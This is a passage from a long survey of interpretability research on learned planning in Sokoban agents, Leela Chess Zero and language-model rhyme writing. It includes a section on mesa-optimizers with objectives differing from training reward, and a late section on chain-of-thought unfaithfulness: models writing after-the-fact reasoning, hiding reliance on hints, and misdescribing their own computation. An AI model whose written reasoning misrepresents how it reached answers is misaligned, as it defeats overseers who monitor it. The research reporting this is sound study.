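1. The box channels pass their arrows to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. The agent channels also work out how to reach the box.
2. Four next-action channels, one for each direction, pick out the arrow at the agent's current square. They do this partly by subtracting box channels from agent channels, and the arrows for one direction suppress the other three.
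3. Four more channels spread the chosen direction across the whole board.
4. The final layers read these four channels and choose the move.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues changed the move 98.9% of the time by editing the channels in the second step and 99.7% of the time by editing those in the third. These are the highest scores in the study, but they are weak evidence of planning because the edited channels already hold the next move. Editing them would change the behaviour even of an agent that never looked ahead.

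The connections in the first two steps are better evidence of readout because they carry parts of the route to the circuits that choose the move. The 86.3% score for box channels supports this, although it measures only the next move. Nobody has reported a mediation analysis that edits a distant part of the route while blocking the connection from the agent channels to the next-action channels. The network passes the readout test because of its wiring, but nobody knows how much of the route's influence passes through these connections.

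### Has anyone moved the target?

None of these studies appears to have moved a target during a level, but the closest experiments changed the walls. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which they added a wall across the decoded route after the agent's first move, and the network switched to a route around the wall in all five. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in three. These are hand-built examples without a success rate, and they do not test whether the route would follow a new goal.

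Two results concern targets more directly. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. Steering with it worked 4.6% of the time on average and 13.2% at best. But the probe was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 54.3%, and a poor steering direction can hide a real dependence, as happened with the agent-direction probe. The probe also predicted which target the agent would choose, not where the targets were. In the path-channel study, an informal note reports that ablating one channel changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels. That channel also responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions, so the ablation may have disrupted much more than the goal.

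The kernels suggest that if a target moved, the network should soon start a new chain from its new position, because the network takes in the board on every tick. It's less clear that the old route would disappear, since the known pruning signal comes from obstacles and the target's old square would be empty. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them, which would explain the two levels where it ignored the shortcut.

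The experiment would be easy to run on a level with one box left and two squares it can still reach. Researchers could move the target from one square to the other, first on the board and then only in the target channels. Until someone does this, the goal-change test remains open for Sokoban networks.

### A route or a map of values?

A network could choose good moves by storing the value of every push from every square, without representing a route. The path channels have some features of such a map of values. They hold a number for each square and direction. Targets raise the numbers for directions that lead to them, walls lower the numbers, and the network selects the direction with the highest number. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the channels to a Q function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each situation.

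Three findings count against a pure value map. First, the arrows form chains that connect particular boxes to particular targets, and the probes read "never" on most other squares. A value map would assign pushes to squares that no box will reach as well. Second, the long-term channels store a later push for a square that another box has to cross first, so the network represents some of the order of events. Third, the values do not measure reward. Each extra move lowers the reward by 0.1, yet the values don't fall along a longer route. The network usually picks the shorter route because that chain connects first. When the researchers removed this head start, the network picked the longer, 13-square route.

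The 2024 study also looked for values attached to whole routes and did not find them. A probe of the full board could recover the network's estimate of its total reward almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. Probes of single squares did less well and gave no sign that the network scores one route against another. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The later study did find two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them, but that mechanism compares the strength of the routes' arrows at a square where they conflict.

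The path channels are therefore best described as holding a route that the network builds by a process resembling the spread of values. They can hold several candidate routes in the first few ticks, but usually only one per box remains by the time the agent moves. The channels still don't hold a full sequence of moves. The agent sometimes pushes one box, then another, then returns to the first, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch.

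Whether the network evaluates its routes depends on whether checking feasibility counts as evaluation. Its kernels encode where a push will leave a box, walls erase routes that cannot work, and the network changes a route when two boxes are heading for the same target. This meets the condition that a planner predicts consequences. But these mechanisms mainly test whether a route is feasible, and there is little evidence that the network predicts how good each feasible route would be.

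### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Training searches for a network that earns a high reward. The resulting network is a mesa-optimizer if it also searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. The idea matters for AI safety because that objective may differ from the one used in training.

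Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say that their network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, and that this settles whether such systems exist. As evidence, they point to its planning process and to the values in its path channels. These values don't include the cost of each move, so they differ, harmlessly, from the training reward.

The first half of the case is fairly strong. The network builds candidate routes, discards those that fail and acts on the ones that survive. Bush and colleagues found that it drew routes from boxes to targets even in unfamiliar conditions, on boards with five or six boxes and on boards where the agent was missing.

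The case for the second half is weaker, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly and uses to score the options. In the Sokoban network, the goal of getting boxes to targets is built into the weights that start chains at boxes and targets, and researchers have not found a separate score. The network is somewhere between an explicit optimizer and a thermostat, which acts as if it had a goal without representing one.

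The evidence that the network's objective differs from the training reward is also weak. The network as a whole takes route length into account, since its reward estimate probably depends on it and the network tends to take short routes in normal play. It took the longer of two routes only after the researchers had written most of both into its memory. An agent can pursue the training objective slightly imperfectly without having a different objective.

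The network is a mesa-optimizer in the loose sense that it learned to find its own way to an outcome. It meets the strict definition only if it represents the goal separately from the route. If researchers changed only the target signal and the network then built a route to the new location, that would be much better evidence of an internal objective.

### One game and a handful of networks

The detailed account of path channels comes from one network, whose channels the researchers labelled by hand. They used an automatic method on four more networks trained from different random starting points. It found 28 to 36 path and next-action channels in each, along with similar extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the same competition between directions. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1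 score of 73.7%. Bush and colleagues' network adds some independent support, since they trained it separately and gave it a different encoding of the board.

Evidence from other designs is mostly limited to decoding. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe on a network without memory and predicted its box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network must compute its route from scratch before every move, and the route does not improve as the level goes on. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without memory, and reported preliminary probe results from a simplified version of Pac-Man.

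Sokoban also suits this kind of planning unusually well. The whole board is visible, every push has a certain result, and the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a search from both ends. The DRC stores its memory as a grid that matches the board, so it can mark a route on the corresponding squares. A network without such a grid would have to store routes in another form and might not have path channels. Even in the network they know best, the researchers find that moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

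## Chess networks against the four tests

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built around a neural network that starts its computation afresh on every turn. Researchers can decode from the network the move it should make after its opponent's reply, and they have shown that its current move depends on that information. They have also identified thousands of positions in which the network finds a winning move partway through its computation but then plays a different move.

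### One pass for each position

Leela normally pairs its network with a search procedure that tries out moves, as MuZero does. To see what the network had learned to do by itself, researchers switched the search off and studied the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The network still plays well without search. A bot using only a similar network earned ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

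The policy network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model does a word or part of a word. Each square has its own 768 activations, which pass through 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. The network then scores each move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the move's target square). Anything the network has computed about the rest of the board can affect the choice only if it reaches one of those squares.

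Unlike the Sokoban networks with memory, Leela runs its layers once and discards the results. The standard version also receives the seven previous positions as input, but these don't include anything the network computed at the time.

A plan in such an agent can last only for a single pass. The network might form a sequence of moves in its middle layers, use it to choose the first move, and lose the rest. After the opponent replies, it must work out its next move from the new position. Bush and colleagues' definition allows for this because it doesn't require the agent to keep its plans. But if the network plays a move that a probe decoded one turn earlier, it has computed that move again rather than carried out a stored intention. It also can't keep following an outdated plan, or benefit from extra thinking time as the Sokoban networks do.

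A single pass may still allow a lot of look-ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes how a transformer with $k$ layers can search a graph $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 4,097 steps for 15 layers. Chess is much messier than the graphs in that analysis, so the formula doesn't predict how far Leela looks ahead.

### Decoding the follow-up

The first evidence of look-ahead in Leela came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line of play for both sides. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but that were difficult for a much weaker network, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving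 a rook to h4. The rook move is the follow-up, the move that the network's side makes after the opponent's reply.

To find the follow-up, the probe compares the activations at the first move's target square, g6 in this example, with those at every square $y$ on the board. It picks the square with the highest score:

$$s(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{\text{g6}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at a square, and $U$ and $V$ are tables of learned weights. The probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for a linear probe on one Sokoban layer, so it could be computing part of the answer itself. On puzzles it had not trained on, it found the follow-up's target square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights was right 15% of the time, so most of the accuracy depends on what Leela has learned.

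But this test of prediction is incomplete, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of its side's moves in the best line. In these puzzles, the best follow-up is also the one Leela would play, so we can't tell whether the probe reads Leela's own line or just solves the puzzle. Leela passes the prediction test on puzzles it solves, but this experiment provides no evidence about the others.

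### From the future square to the present move

Activation patching shows that the network uses information about the follow-up. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a nearly identical board by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They chose changes that stopped Leela from choosing the solution but had little effect on the weaker network, so the difference was probably not obvious at a glance. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

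They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In layer 10, patching the follow-up's target square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle from the other 61, which excluded the first move's target and the altered square. Patching that square lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

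The most important square was the altered square in early layers, the follow-up move's target square in middle layers, and the first move's target square in late layers. We would expect this order if the network works out the follow-up and then uses it to choose the first move.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), carries some of this information. Like every head, it has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. In the knight sacrifice, one of these weights controls how much g6 receives from h4. When the researchers set the corresponding weight to zero in each puzzle, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

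Leela also seems to work out what a piece could do after the follow-up. The researchers identified 78 heads that link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. They blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up from carrying information out of its target square, except to the square where the piece currently stood. For a rook about to land on h4, this would hide what it could attack from there. In puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network must therefore be using information about a position that is not yet on the board.

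These results are enough for Leela to pass the intervention test on the puzzles studied, although the evidence is less complete than for Sokoban. Researchers have disrupted the follow-up and made the solution less likely, but none of these studies reports inserting a different line and making Leela play that line's first move, as Bush and colleagues did with routes.

Leela also passes the readout test, because attention head L12H12 carries information from the follow-up's square to a square the network uses to score the current move. But removing this connection had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so the information probably takes other paths too. A mediation analysis could measure how much each path carries.

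Most of the evidence comes from sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Before selection, the figure was 47%. When the two squares differed, the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Leela may therefore have some machinery specific to sacrifices, and we can't infer from these results how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

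### How far ahead?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to puzzles whose solutions take five or seven moves, counting both sides. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the current choice in most groups of puzzles. Patching that of the seventh had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to fade out about three of its own moves beyond the current one.

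When one side moves to a square, the other captures there and the next move lands elsewhere, L12H12 tends to carry information back from that last square, whether the pattern starts on the first, third or fifth move. Memorising particular combinations would not require such a general mechanism. But a learned rule about sacrifices might produce it, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

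There is less evidence that the network uses the opponent's replies. Cruz could decode them accurately, but patching their target squares had no clear effect. This gap is significant because whether a line of chess works depends on how the opponent responds. The choice of puzzles may partly explain the result, since the replies are nearly always obvious. Patching may also be a poor way to detect the replies' role. If it kept the network from accounting for the opponent's best reply, the first move would look no worse, so we would not expect its probability to fall.

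### Solutions that the network drops

The prediction test is incomplete without Leela's errors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studied one kind of error using the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to its middle layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output.

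In one example, the winning move gives up a rook. Its probability was 88% after layer 10, 61% just before the last layer, and 12% in the output, below two rook moves that give up nothing.

Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They included only puzzles where Leela would find the rest of the winning line if someone played the first move for it. The table compares the two sets. The last two rows come from Leela's value head, a second output that estimates the chance of winning.

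| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the follow-up probe | 90% | 79% |
| Estimated chance of winning before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Estimated chance of winning after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The follow-up is therefore still decodable when the network makes the wrong choice. Some of the drop from 90% to 79% may be due to the positions, since probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

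The follow-up also still has a causal effect. Patching its target square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles tested. Sandmann and colleagues then examined 2,068 of these in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the other weights in that head. Cutting a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

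These percentages are lower bounds, because the information may also reach the first move by other paths. But they don't show whether look-ahead produced the middle-layer answer in every forgotten puzzle. More than three-quarters of the correct moves are captures, and a similar share are checks, so a simple preference for forcing moves could sometimes rank the correct move first.

### What overrides the solution

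In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious moves. To test this, they scored moves with formulas from an older chess program that measure features such as king safety and the threats each side faces. The middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards safer ones.

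Steering Leela to put less weight on the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, and steering in random directions had a much smaller effect. A preference for safe play therefore appears to suppress many correct moves.

But some recoveries may not be rescued solutions. Puzzle answers are often aggressive, so making the network bolder should help even when it hasn't found the answer. On the 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten solutions. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had picked the right move, which shows how much bolder play can achieve without a correct answer to uncover. The gap between the two rates is good evidence that the earlier computation matters.

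The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. Leela learns to match the results of its search procedure, and when the researchers ran that procedure on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. The network had probably learned a caution that works well in most games and applied it in positions where it was wrong.

### A rejected plan or a failed test?

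Rats that replay a path into a shock zone and then turn back may be rejecting a plan because of where it leads. Leela could be doing the same when it rejects a sacrifice, but this would count as rejecting a plan only if the cause was a predicted bad outcome, not a general bias against risky-looking moves.

The outcomes make it hard to argue that Leela rejected the winning line on those grounds. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the line ends in checkmate, often only two of the player's own moves away. A player who has seen the line through to mate has no further danger to weigh. When the researchers applied the value head to the positions after each move, it rated the position after the correct move above the one after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. Under a test set in advance that required Leela to follow the line it values most, those puzzles would count as failures.

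Leela makes those evaluations in separate passes, though, after someone has put the new position on the board. Before the move, it gives itself only a 21.6% chance of winning, as if it had missed the win or misjudged it. This number is less informative than it looks, because a good value estimate takes into account how the player is likely to move:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(m)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the probability that Leela plays move $m$, and $V(m)$ is its estimated chance of winning afterwards. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and an average estimated chance of winning of 75.7%, weighted by that probability, so it contributes 12.8 percentage points. Other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. A network that evaluated the sacrifice correctly but rarely played it would therefore give the same low chance of winning as one that evaluated it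 incorrectly.

A better way to settle the question is to compare pairs of positions with the same sacrifice, which leads to mate in one position but fails in the other because of a single distant piece. If the last layers reduce the sacrifice's probability equally in both, they are reacting to the kind of move. If they reduce it much more where the sacrifice fails, they are using the predicted outcome. None of these studies reports this comparison. For now, the puzzles that end in mate make general caution the more likely explanation, so these puzzles are better classed as failures of the prediction test than as rejected plans.

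The probe could not have decoded a line that began with Leela's mistake, because Sandmann and colleagues trained it on the winning line and gave it the correct first move's target square. A fairer test would label each position with Leela's own choice, a strong reply and Leela's next move. If a probe could decode that line too, Leela would be representing both the solution and the line it was about to follow.

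Forgotten puzzles suggest a possible explanation for rats whose replay does not match their choice, since a replayed route could push a rat towards one arm but be outweighed by a stronger preference for another. That influence should still sometimes decide a close choice, as it apparently does in the puzzles Leela solves. Gillespie's group found almost no link between replay and choice in the eight-arm maze, so competition between preferences doesn't reconcile their results with the planning account.

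### A goal that never moves

No change to Leela's input is directly equivalent to moving the food in a maze. Training built the goal of winning into Leela's weights, and no part of the input specifies a different one. The altered boards that Jenner and colleagues used do change the best move, but moving a piece is more like adding a wall to the maze than moving the food. The researchers used those boards only for patching and did not report whether the decoded follow-up switched to a new winning line.

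On an ordinary board, the nearest substitute for changing the goal is to move the enemy king, since the king's square is where checkmate must happen. The experimenter would look for pairs of positions that differ only in that square, where both have a forced win but the follow-ups differ. A probe trained on other positions should then decode the new follow-up. As a control, the experimenter would move an irrelevant piece the same distance. The test is still imperfect because a king also blocks lines and defends squares, so moving it changes the routes as well as the goal.

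*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) made a similar edit for another purpose. It moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square to separate the parts of a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. The network in that study, Maia-3, imitates human players and takes the rating of the player to imitate as an input, so Litman could change its behaviour without changing the board or the weights. However, changing the rating affects how well the network plays but not its goal, and the study did not decode future moves.

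A cleaner test would be to train a network with an extra input that specifies an enemy piece to capture. Suppose White has a knight on d5, and Black has trapped rooks on a8 and g8. The knight can reach a8 through b6 or c7, and g8 through e7 or f6. If the experimenter changes only the specified target from a8 to g8, the decoded follow-up should change from a capture on a8 to a capture on g8, and the first move should change to match.

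The probe would need training examples with both kinds of target. In Maia-3, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the attention heads that mattered for knight forks by 0.88 layers out of eight. A new goal might likewise move the follow-up information to a different layer, and a probe trained under only one goal could miss it. Nobody has run either version of the goal-change test on chess networks.

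### Look-ahead, search and planning

Look-ahead requires a network to use future moves to choose its present one, but the network might consider only one line. Search means considering several lines and choosing among them. Planning, as Bush and colleagues define it, requires the network to evaluate a sequence but not to compare it with another. A network that recalls a familiar combination and plays it without checking it would be looking ahead without searching or planning.

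Leela looks ahead in many difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines, but Cruz did, using 609 puzzles in which Leela was split between two first moves, each with its own likely follow-up. Patching the follow-up square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two lines than it seems. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less attractive raises the probabilities of the others. The experiment suggests that Leela computes follow-ups for both lines, but it might score each line separately and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities.

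A newer Leela network appears to work in much the same way, scoring candidate moves largely separately and taking the best. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features, which are simpler components that often have a recognisable meaning in chess. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two likeliest moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the combined set. The overlap was 8.39% when the network was undecided and 1.63% when it strongly preferred one move. Scoring candidates separately is a limited form of search, different from using what is learned about one line to decide which to explore next.

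Lin and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that a Leela network evaluates consequences. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and Black's rook does not defend that square. The network has a feature that marks squares the rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The edit left the board unchanged and altered only the network's information about what would happen next. An agent that played a memorised move without checking it should not have responded to the edit.

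The same position shows how this evaluation can go wrong. The network rated a pawn move slightly above immediate checkmate. Removing White's g2 pawn, which had no bearing on the mate, raised its rating of the mating move to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, which resembles the caution Sandmann's group found in the older network.

That example is only one move deep, so it shows that the network evaluates a move, not a sequence. To test longer lines, an experimenter could make two equally small changes to a puzzle, one that makes the winning line fail at the follow-up move and one that leaves it sound. A planner should abandon the first move only when the line no longer works. Jenner and colleagues' altered boards nearly provide this test, but the researchers selected them because Leela abandoned its move, so they can't show how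 often it would keep playing a combination that no longer worked or drop one that still won.

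## Language models and foraging agents against the four tests

A language model writes one token at a time, but unlike Leela it keeps the activations it computed for every previous token. Its attention heads can use them, so a plan formed early in a text can still guide later words. The equivalent of a route is the sequence of words the model has yet to write. Researchers have mostly looked for one of those words, the last in a line of verse, because rhyme restricts it in advance.

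### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case, in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

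Researchers trained a second network to reproduce part of the language model's computation with 30 million features, similar to those found in Leela. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then edited these features in the model itself:

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.
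- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.
- In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had no effect at any token other than the line break.

They also traced why the model wrote "like". The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which in turn promoted "like".

This is good evidence for the intervention test, but the researchers decoded a destination, not a route. In that respect, the result resembles the theta sweeps that point at a rat's goal, although "rabbit" also shapes the words leading up to it. There is little sign that the model evaluates the destination. When the researchers injected "green" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which broke the rhyme. A model that checked its ending might have gone back to "night", though a strong enough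 injection could override such a check.

It is also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes.

### The same experiment on open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it encoded a future token and suppressing it early had three effects: the next token changed, at least one token in between changed, and the future token no longer appeared. No feature met this standard. The features for "habit" affected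 the output only immediately before the model wrote the word, so it seems to have improvised.

The same model did meet the standard on some programming tasks. In one, it had to write code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which required a "1" later in the line. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test.

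Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, redirected rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and in Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 1B. But the edits worked at the last token of the prompt, and in the paper's main example only the rhyming word was left to write, which makes the test close to editing a maze agent's next move. A July 2026 correction added that edits at the line break have no effect in these models.

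Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before that word. The probes worked well in the largest models of three families, but in ordinary text, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They counted how often the second line took the other rhyme:

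| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information the probe decoded at the line break. The other models produced their rhyme by attending back to the last word of the first line. Patching that word changes which rhyme is required, so it is more like changing the goal than editing a plan.

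The probe results are also an incomplete test of prediction. A probe can score well by detecting the first line's rhyme sound and guessing a common word that fits. To show that it detects the model's choice, the probe would have to beat a baseline that is also given the first line.

### Do the words in between prepare the rhyme?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reached the broader conclusion that planning of this kind is universal. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The case for planning in the other models therefore depends on whether the words before the rhyme are chosen to lead to it.

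To test this, the researchers removed the last word of each model's second line and asked the model to fill the gap without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the line towards a different rhyme, the models tended to choose a word with that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less preparation in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the larger ones produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the wording written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did. This may be compatible with the result from Maar and colleagues, who left the wording as the only clue. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and continued steering while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution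 from the wording.

Even a real contribution may not show that the model has chosen an ending. A model could favour words that suit an "-ight" rhyme throughout the line without settling on "night" or "light". Hanna and Ameisen describe a circuit in Qwen3 14B that works much like improvisation. Features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Occasionally, though, the model prepares a short phrase, such as "in the night", before writing it.

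The researchers found clearer planning in a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while models with under 2 billion parameters always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers prevented those features from influencing any others, so the "accountant" features must act mainly through features that select the article. The model therefore passes what amounts to a small mediation analysis, but its plan extends only to the word after the article.

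### From the line break to the next word

For rhymes, the readout test requires researchers to find what carries the planned ending to the words that follow. Ma and Rui identified five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only this path changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer changed it 63% of the time. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. These results don't identify the heads that read the rhyme information from the line break, which the readout test requires.

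Maar and colleagues found two such readers, both attention heads, in Gemma 2 9B. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards an "-ain" rhyme at the line break, "sun and rain" became more likely than "every trick". Copying only the two heads' outputs from the steered run reproduced 89% of that change. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

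This is the most direct evidence of readout in these studies, although it comes from only four examples. The same heads also attend to the last word of the first line, so they could be retrieving the required sound as well as a planned ending.

None of these studies has fully run the goal-change test. Several groups changed the rhyme sound, which is the goal in a couplet, but measured only what the model wrote. Ma and Rui's prompt pairs would suit the test well. An experimenter could change "fright" to "fear" and check whether the word decoded at the line break changes to one that rhymes with "fear" and then appears at the end of the next line.

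### Features that help now and later

A probe may predict later words even if the model computed nothing specifically for them. In a story about a storm, a feature for bad weather helps the model predict "wind" as the next word. The same feature lets a probe predict that "rain" will appear soon.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something to help predict a later token, even though it is no use for the next one. Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because it also uses errors on later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier ones.

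Wu and colleagues blocked that training signal and measured how much worse the model became. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average prediction error rose only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not use the activations of earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. Most of the benefit of using those activations therefore came from information that was already useful when the model computed it. But blocking the signal increased the error more in larger models, in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The model also learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that required advance computation.

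Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, applied the distinction to individual features in Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature at position $i$ and calculated

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

where $d_j$ is the resulting change in the model's prediction of token $j$. A feature with a high $Q$ matters more for later tokens than for the next one. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, probes for later tokens should rely most on features with a high $Q$. They relied more on features with a low $Q$, for tokens up to five places further on.

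This is strong evidence for breadcrumbs in that model's ordinary text, and it makes decoding alone a poor sign of planning. It doesn't explain the results of the rhyme edits in larger models, since Gemma 2 2B also improvised on the carrot line. But those results don't rule out breadcrumbs either, because a later attention head can use information the model computed for another purpose. Measuring $Q$ for Haiku's "rabbit" features would help distinguish planning from breadcrumbs. If removing them barely changed the first word of the second line but changed the last, the model would be computing them mainly for the later word.

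### Plans written out as text

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent in the two-route maze might write, "The left-hand route is shorter, so I will go left." Researchers can read this plan without a probe, but they still need to test whether the agent's turn depends on the text.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, because the model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that led to "rabbit". Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often produced arguments for it. In a simpler example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, but when asked how it had done so, it described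 carrying the one.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Such omissions are a serious problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. They show that the written reasoning is incomplete, but the answer could still depend on it.

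To test dependence, the experimenter has to change the text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue. In the maze, the experimenter would change "left" to "right" in the written plan and see which way the agent turns. *Why2Speak* (2026) adds a control by comparing full reasoning with reasoning cut off halfway and with neutral filler of the same length. The content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence on whether the model decided to step in.

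*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and concludes that the causal role of the text depends on how hard the task is. As with steering, if the answer doesn't change, the model may have corrected the error, so the experimenter should check the later reasoning for a correction.

### Agents that forage

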